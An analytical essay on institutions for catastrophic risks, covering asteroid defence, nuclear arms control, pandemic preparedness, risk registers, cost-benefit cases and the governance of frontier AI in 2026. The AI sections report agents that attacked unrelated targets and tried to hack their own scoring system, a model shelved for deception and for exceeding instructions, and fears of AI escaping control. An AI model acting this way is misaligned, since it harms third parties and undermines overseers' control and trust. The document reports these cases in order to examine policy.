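Surveys make deflection far easier by finding asteroids earlier. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 160 kilometres off course in six months and about 3,200 kilometres, half the Earth's radius, in ten years, not counting the further shift caused by the change in its orbit. A spacecraft that could not deflect an asteroid found months before impact might therefore be enough for one found decades ahead.

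The warning system had its first real use in 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, and by 27 January they put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 above 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sent its first formal warning to the United Nations. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) recounts the warning, which followed a procedure that had existed for more than a decade. NASA's film *Planetary Defenders* (2026) follows the astronomers who raced to determine the asteroid's orbit. The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% in mid-February and fell to almost zero within a week.

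Good tracking normally makes an asteroid's estimated chance of impact rise and then collapse, which can look like a false alarm. Early observations fit a wide band of possible paths, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that band that the Earth covers. If the band is 100 Earths wide, the chance is about 1%. If better observations shrink it to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Usually, further narrowing leaves the Earth outside the band, and the chance drops to zero.

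Astronomers kept observing the asteroid 2024 YR4 after the all-clear for the Earth because it still had a small chance of hitting the Moon. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres and reports that measurements by the Webb space telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact on either body for at least 100 years.

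A small asteroid could wreck a city but could not threaten humanity. Small asteroids are common enough to sustain the surveys, the warning procedure and public interest between the large ones, and few other state risks give institutions such regular practice. Planetary defence is also cheap, no country gains from weakening it, and a legislature can check progress by counting the asteroids found. The main gap is speed, since no country keeps a deflection spacecraft ready to launch.

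### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have none of those advantages. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. In 1987 they agreed to open round-the-clock centres to exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. These arrangements cost very little, but nobody can say how many wars they prevented. They also depend on the other side answering. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

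Hotlines suit the way nuclear war escalates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class nuclear war as a "leverage" risk, in which a few people can set off enormous damage in very few steps. That leaves little opportunity to respond, but blocking even one step can prevent most of the harm.

Arms control reduces the number of weapons that any failure could release. The world's arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since their Cold War peak, mostly through American and Russian cuts. The last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so most of the monitoring ended years before the limits did.

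New START expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein observed that the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They also mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits, but the United States declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that when the six months ended, the two governments were not discussing the matter and Moscow saw no point in making further offers.

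On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far too little. The three countries had made the same statement with Britain and France in 2022, and that time they also named a world without nuclear weapons as the final goal. The five have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without any concrete result on disarmament, so a standing forum is not enough.

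The Arms Control Association wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and to add no warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. The limit on adding warheads matters because the United States and Russia both have stored warheads they could load fairly quickly. A freeze would be easier to agree on than a new treaty, though the five would still need some way to check it. It would also only keep the danger at its present level.

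Far more money goes to nuclear weapons than to reducing the risk they pose. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that all the measures on their list for reducing nuclear risk would together cost at most about $10 billion over a decade. The list includes taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems and giving international inspectors more capacity. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how well such measures would work. Some analysts fear, for example, that a country whose missiles were off alert would rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, and that the rush could start a war.

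### Pandemics

Early detection matters a great deal because an outbreak grows step by step. If infections double every week, a health service that notices them four weeks sooner faces one-sixteenth as many cases.

Governments have been poor at funding that continuously. PREDICT, an American programme that looked for dangerous animal viruses and trained laboratories abroad, cost about $200 million over ten years. Its main funding ran out in September 2019, a few months before Covid-19 appeared. A newer idea is to sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything spreading unusually fast. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of $18.4 billion to build such a system for the whole United States and $10.4 billion a year to run it. Running costs would make up at least four-fifths of the total over a decade, and they are the easiest costs for a later government to cut.

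The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of rich democracies backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Covid vaccines took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The plan depends on work done between pandemics, which includes developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause one and keeping trial sites and factories ready. In an emergency, scientists would then only need to adapt an existing design. CEPI, the international coalition behind the plan, asked donors for $3.5 billion over five years, and a conference in 2022 raised about $1.5 billion.

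Even if the mission succeeds, an unchecked outbreak that doubles every week would grow about 20,000-fold in the 100 days before the first doses were ready. Vaccinating the world would take months more. Quarantines and protective equipment have to slow the spread in the meantime, and a vaccine will help most in countries where they have done so.

The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. It is legally binding in form, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex is meant to get countries that find a dangerous pathogen to share samples and genetic data quickly, in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of their output during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

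The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. The following month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) asked heads of government to help finish the work. In September the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to leave out influenza, and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement would then need some ratifications, so it may not take effect until eight years or more after Covid began. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

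Love (2026) criticises the bargain itself in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, arguing that withholding samples gives poorer countries little leverage because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He adds that tracing who used which sequence may be impractical, and that conditions on access would slow research needed in an emergency. He would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the products, where governments already have power over manufacturers. His proposal looks easier to enforce, but it relies on the governments that control the biggest markets, mostly rich countries with the least to gain from sharing.

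The institutions that guard against deliberate and accidental releases of pathogens are even weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the convention had a staff of four and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Shulman and Thornley endorse his proposal to raise the budget to $80 million a year.

### How governments sort sudden and slow risks

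Most of these bodies deal with one danger each. Governments also try to assess all dangers together, and Britain does so more openly than most. Its National Risk Register, first published in 2008, covers "acute" risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as floods, attacks and pandemics. The 2025 edition lists 89 of these risks. In July 2025 the government added a Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 slower problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and AI.

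Dividing dangers by how fast the harm arrives is useful to emergency planners, because a flood needs boats and sandbags while antibiotic resistance needs years of changes in prescribing. But both fast and slow dangers can be either state risks or transition risks.

| | Sudden harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|
| State risk | Asteroid impact, nuclear war, pandemic | Climate change |
| Transition risk | Loss of control over a newly built AI system | Gradual disempowerment |

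A register organised by speed can show an official which dangers need an emergency plan, but not which will still exist in fifty years or which call for preparation before a particular step is taken. This limitation matters most for AI, which is listed among the chronic problems although some of its worst outcomes could be sudden.

The register's scales also obscure the dangers that matter most for survival. Officials estimate how likely each scenario is within five years, or within two for deliberate attacks. A hazard with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year has a 0.5% chance over five years, which puts it in the second-lowest of five likelihood bands, but it has a 9.5% chance over a century. The highest band for harm starts at about 1,000 British deaths. A disaster that killed everyone in the country would therefore get the same score as one that killed 1,000 people, despite causing nearly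 70,000 times as many deaths.

Separating the two lists can also hide connections between them. Many chronic problems are risk factors that raise c, g or e for several acute dangers at once. For example, a health service with no spare beds copes worse with a new virus, a flood or an attack.

### Why protection wears out

Protection against rare disasters is hard to keep up partly because its success is hard to distinguish from luck. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 50 years without one is 61%. A programme that halves the annual risk raises that chance to 78%. A politician who sees 50 years without a disaster has therefore learned very little about whether the programme works, and can easily conclude that it was never necessary.

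John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* sorts the causes of short-sighted government into ignorance, motivation and institutions. People know less about distant effects, so giving them less weight is partly rational. But people also react more to vivid events than to statistics, and they extrapolate from the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that some officials may have expected the new coronavirus to behave like SARS and MERS instead of looking at how contagious and deadly it was. Because of elections, politicians usually plan two to five years ahead and want benefits that voters will notice before the next vote. Promises that outlast a government are hard to believe, so voters are reluctant to pay now for protection that a successor may cancel.

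The benefits also extend to other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so most of the people an American programme saved from a global catastrophe would live elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Each country would still be tempted to let the others pay.

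The people with the most to lose from extinction are those not yet born, and they cannot vote, sue or donate to a campaign.

Decay is dangerous because the total hazard is the product of the three numbers in the formula. If neglect makes each number 5% worse a year, the hazard rises by 16% a year and doubles in less than five years, although the managers of any single layer would see nothing alarming.

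An institution can be abolished even if it does good work. The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress from 1972 and produced 750 studies before Congress abolished it in 1995. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and an analysis that credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

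### The cost-benefit case for paying more

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore future generations. Their argument uses the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, which puts a price on small reductions in people's chance of dying.

They expect their ten-year programme to cost less than $400 billion. The items they price total $319.6 billion.

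| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's 2023 pandemic plan, repeated for a second five years | $176.4 billion |
| Wastewater sequencing across the United States | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

They assume that the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The expected number of American lives saved is therefore

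0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

At $7 million per life saved, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the total benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits by 7% a year, the highest rate agencies use. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

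The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a thousand versions of the present world and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. They put the total risk for the decade at 1.85%, so the programme would have to remove about 3% of that to break even, which seems modest. But if the true risk were ten times lower, as many superforecasters would suspect, it would have to remove a third, which is much less plausible.

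For pandemics, a stronger argument requires no forecast of anything unprecedented. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a yearly risk of about 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the whole pandemic part of the programme costs.

Poor items can also go unnoticed in a bundle with good ones. Pandemic measures make up 94% of the priced total, and the wastewater system alone accounts for more than a third. The nuclear and AI items are so cheap that they could pass the test on their own with a very small effect, while the wastewater system would need an effect large enough to justify its $122 billion cost.

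Cost-benefit analysis also usually favours maintaining a defence for another decade over ending the danger for good, because at a 7% discount rate a life saved in 50 years counts for about 3% as much as one saved today. The resilience layer fares worst under this test. A refuge that kept 1,000 people alive through a global catastrophe would save lives worth $7 billion, at $7 million each. The chance of needing it in a given decade is 1.85%, so the test would justify spending about $130 million, but it would ignore the possibility that those 1,000 people would be the only ones left to rebuild.

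Shulman and Thornley accept this limit. They count refuges among the "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today, and think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay. They argue that voters would soon reject the sacrifices demanded by a policy that put the far future first, and that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by nearly as much. Their claim about voters is convincing, but their claim about risk depends on most of the available reduction being cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test, and it is least secure for resilience.

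A more basic objection is that better cost-benefit estimates may not increase spending. Governments have known for decades that preparing for pandemics is worth the money. If they underspend because they look no further than the next election, another favourable estimate will have no more effect than the earlier ones did.

### Giving future people a voice

John and MacAskill propose four reforms intended to change the incentives. Their chapter appeared in Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection of essays on long-term policy.

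Governments would create research institutes with a broad mandate to report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations might choose the researchers so that politicians don't. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is a working example, and John and MacAskill credit it with making the civil service more open to considering unlikely but extreme events.

A "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary. Ireland's 2016 citizens' assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, which shows that such bodies can influence governments on divisive questions.

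Legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact assessment" for any law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The softest version relies on legislators' embarrassment, while a stricter one would make a law's sponsors pay an insurance premium against the long-term damage they expect it to do.

The last and most speculative proposal is an upper house of parliament whose only task is to protect future generations. Its members' pensions would depend on how well things turned out decades later, perhaps as judged by their successors.

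Recent history suggests that all of these institutions face a dilemma, because strong powers may not last and advice is easy to ignore. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012, and neither office kept its powers for long. John and MacAskill conclude that strong institutions do not yet survive changes of government, and recommend starting with advisory ones. Wales offers some support for this, since its future generations commissioner, whose powers are mainly advisory, has been in place since 2016. But the Office of Technology Assessment did not survive, even though it too was only advisory.

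It is also unclear who would speak for future generations. Nobody can ask people in 2300 what they want, so any group that gains influence over the assembly, the performance measures or the pensions can present its own wishes as theirs. The Irish assembly's members had a much easier task because they were discussing laws they would live under themselves. This objection has less force for existential risk than for most policies, because almost any future generation would want to exist and have some control over its affairs.

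Impact assessments may do harm by delaying useful projects. Environmental reviews have held up wind farms and railways as well as polluting factories, and a posterity assessment could hold up a new vaccine plant. An exemption for protective projects would help, but sponsors would then describe other projects as protective too.

Institutions with a single, narrow task may suit state risks better than those that represent future generations in general. The asteroid surveys have lasted for decades with a single task, a numerical target in law and a list that anyone can check. A legislature could set similar targets for how quickly the country detects a new pathogen or how many months of food it could supply after a failed harvest, and require a public drill each year. New START also set numerical limits on nuclear arsenals, but such limits need a rival's consent.

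## Institutions for dangerous transitions

Numerical targets and yearly drills suit a danger that is present every year, because officials can compare this year's results with last year's. They cannot do this for a transition, which happens only once or a few times. People therefore need a way to decide beforehand whether to make the transition, and a way to hold everyone to that decision.

### What a risky step requires

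Suppose a step would cause a catastrophe with probability q if people simply took it. A review beforehand would recognise a real danger with probability d. The finding helps only if somebody can then stop the project, which works with probability s, and only if nobody else takes the same step, which has probability c. The remaining risk is

q × (1 − d × s × c)

If q is 10%, d is 0.8, and s and c are both 0.9, the risk falls to 3.5%. A perfect review would lower it to 1.9%. But if there is a 70% chance that a rival goes ahead regardless, the risk is 7.8% with the original review and power to stop. If d, s or c is zero, the other two do not reduce the risk at all, so even the best safety tests achieve nothing if nobody has to act on them. This differs from defence against a pandemic, where each layer can prevent some harm alone.

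A review also needs conditions agreed in advance, because a team that has spent years and billions of dollars on a project will be tempted to relax them once it sees the results. A successful step may also leave a state risk behind, as the first nuclear test did, so somebody has to plan for that risk before it arrives.

### When the first failure is final

Most safety rules come from accidents. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, and airlines fix the fault in every other aircraft of that type. This approach would not work for an existential catastrophe, which would leave nobody to investigate and nothing to fix.

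Past success is limited evidence that the next step is safe. If ten similar steps have all gone well, the risk of each could still have been as high as 26%. At that risk, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 5%, so such a run would be unusual but plausible. The next step may also differ from the earlier ones. If a stronger AI system has dangers that weaker ones lacked, the earlier successes provide little evidence about whether it is safe.

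People can still learn from theory, small experiments and near misses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats a 2026 incident as a near miss. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that scored their work. The incident, named after OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He reports similar but milder incidents at other companies, including his own. People can learn from such incidents only if companies disclose them and the eventual disaster would resemble them.

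### The most optimistic actor decides

In a race, each party moves faster than it would like because it fears losing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that arises even among people who want only what is best for everyone. If any of them can take a step alone, and each relies on personal judgement, the step will be taken more often than is optimal. The person who takes it is usually the one who has most overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a parallel with auctions, where the bidder who values the item most highly wins and often pays too much.

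A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Let a project's true value be −1, in any unit, and let each actor's estimate of it contain a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

which is 58% for five actors and 97% for twenty. The table compares three rules for a group of five.

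| Who can start the project | A harmful project (−1) goes ahead | A useful project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| Only all five together | 0.01% | 42% |

Giving everyone a veto just moves the power to the most pessimistic member. A majority vote blocks nearly all harmful projects and lets nearly all useful ones through. Where no vote is possible, actors can compensate by each setting a stricter threshold. If all five waited until their own estimates reached about +0.8, the chance of a harmful project going ahead would fall back to 16%.

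Schubert (2022) lists examples of the unilateralist's curse from outside AI, such as leaking information about weapons, a single country using geoengineering, and the release of rabbits in Australia. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the argument, proposes a norm that discourages people from acting alone when others with the same power have held back.

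That norm sometimes stops dissenters who are right. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action usually does good, and that people mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. This is a good reply for most inventions, because people abandon the bad ones and adopt the good ones, so society gains from letting many people try. It is much weaker for a step that nobody can undo. The model also exaggerates the curse when actors share the same information, since five people who make the same mistake behave like one person, though a vote would not correct that mistake either.

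### The calculations before the first nuclear test

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, also in the group, soon found reasons to think this could not happen. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research, and the work continued.

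The full argument appears in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Using assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the loss was larger at every temperature, by a factor of at least 1.6. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

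Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe later wrote that ignition had been impossible, with no odds to weigh. If the physics was right, Bethe's answer is the better one, but the physics might have contained a mistake. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

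P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is no risk of ignition if the safety argument is sound, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 100 chance of ignition. The total risk is then ten in a million, about three times Compton's limit, and all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. American designers made a similar mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

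The Manhattan Project therefore had a competent review and, if Compton's memory was accurate, a condition for stopping. But the reviewers worked for the project, secrecy kept out independent physicists, and nobody consulted the people who would be put at risk. If the review had found a serious danger, stopping the test would have depended entirely on the consciences of a few managers, in the middle of a war that they believed the bomb might decide.

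### Asilomar

Thirty years later, biologists dealt openly with the risks of a new technique. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, meant that a laboratory might accidentally create a new disease. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues became alarmed. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work until an international meeting could consider them.

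As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had almost no data on the danger, so they used expert judgement to grade experiments by risk and matched each grade to a level of containment. They also called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and kept a few experiments off limits. They ended the pause by agreeing on conditions for resuming the research.

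In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants, so a university that broke them could lose its funding. Companies were exempt, though most followed the rules anyway. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also halted the more hazardous permitted work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed it. As experiments revealed no unusual danger, the institutes began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s.

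Asilomar is often cited as the model for governing a new technology, and its pause had unusual advantages. It was short and narrow, it had a planned end, and few laboratories had the skills to break it. But nobody can show that it prevented a disaster, because the experiments may have been safe anyway. The participants mostly kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the pause did not restrain weapons work, where restraint was most needed. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret programme to make weapons with the same techniques.

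### Mirror bacteria

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria acted much earlier. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards creating the bacteria and gave up that goal. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed the organisms would be safe.

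Their evidence came from existing biology. Immune defences recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and mirror-image molecules would often not fit. Viruses that prey on bacteria would fail for the same reason. Nobody can test this conclusion on a real mirror bacterium without first creating the danger, so the scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was unconvinced, and compared the warning to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime decades later.

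In 2025 scientists held follow-up conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. The recommendation is not binding, so the restraint still depends on researchers and their funders. It is also hard to decide where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who gave the warning want that work to continue. Researchers disagree about whether to allow a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, which would help to make such drugs but would also bring a whole mirror cell much closer.

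Voluntary restraint is more likely to succeed here than with most technologies because the work is slow and expensive, few groups could do it, and nobody yet earns money from it. Restraint gets harder as steps in the work become cheap or profitable, which is a reason to pass binding rules while hardly anyone objects to them.

### Company standards for frontier AI

Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, also, but they compete fiercely and earn money from each advance. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because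 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. This autonomy would have helped sell the model, but it also made the model's faults more dangerous.

The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so the arrangement has the same weakness as the Manhattan Project's review. A release standard also applies only after a company has trained a model and possibly used it internally, and a system capable of escaping control could do so before release. Jain said that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe.

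On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later reached 1,171, and they include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, which no company can provide alone, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

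### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei went further and called for AI companies to slow down, proposing three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that rival developers backed the call, but governments' reactions varied more.

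*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for American law, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined procedure. Outside evaluators would work in every frontier company. The remaining principles are limits on AI improving itself without human involvement and on the pace of the whole industry.

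For self-improvement, he suggests that a much more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment.

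A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If a new generation normally takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. If automation cuts the cycle to 30 days, the same waits lengthen it by 47% and 300%. The rule would delay development little at today's pace but slow a runaway acceleration considerably. It is only a partial brake, because developers could keep using the previous model to help with their work during the wait, and the wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement.

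### What the US government can already do

An executive order of June 2026 created a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In practice, the government has more power than a voluntary framework would give it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

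So officials can already block a model within days, but there are no agreed conditions for doing so. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) in The Information. Developers cannot prepare for a test they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour.

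On 29 September the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The SI Force, a White House task force on superintelligence, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is better than none, but banks and their auditors have shown how badly this arrangement can fail.

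### The bills before Congress

Binding rules need an act of Congress. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have set national standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for more. Their letter called for mandatory government standards, independent testers to check them, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued for independent monitors inside the companies and pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media.

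By early December there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
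| Conditions for release | Government safety standards | Government approval in advance | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | The regulator may set them | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a dangerous transition requires. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which would in effect let it ban full automation. The sponsors, including one Republican, announced the plan on 19 November in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

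The bill's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the rules for that step would take effect after it had happened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow.

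Passage is also uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

All three bills focus on the transition, and far less work has gone into the situation that would follow. Once several developers can build superintelligent systems, somebody will have to decide who may run them and who controls what they do. Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", but no institution yet has the job of writing them.

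### Talks between the United States and China

Under national rules, c, the chance that nobody else takes the step, depends largely on other countries. At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to open a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A few days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

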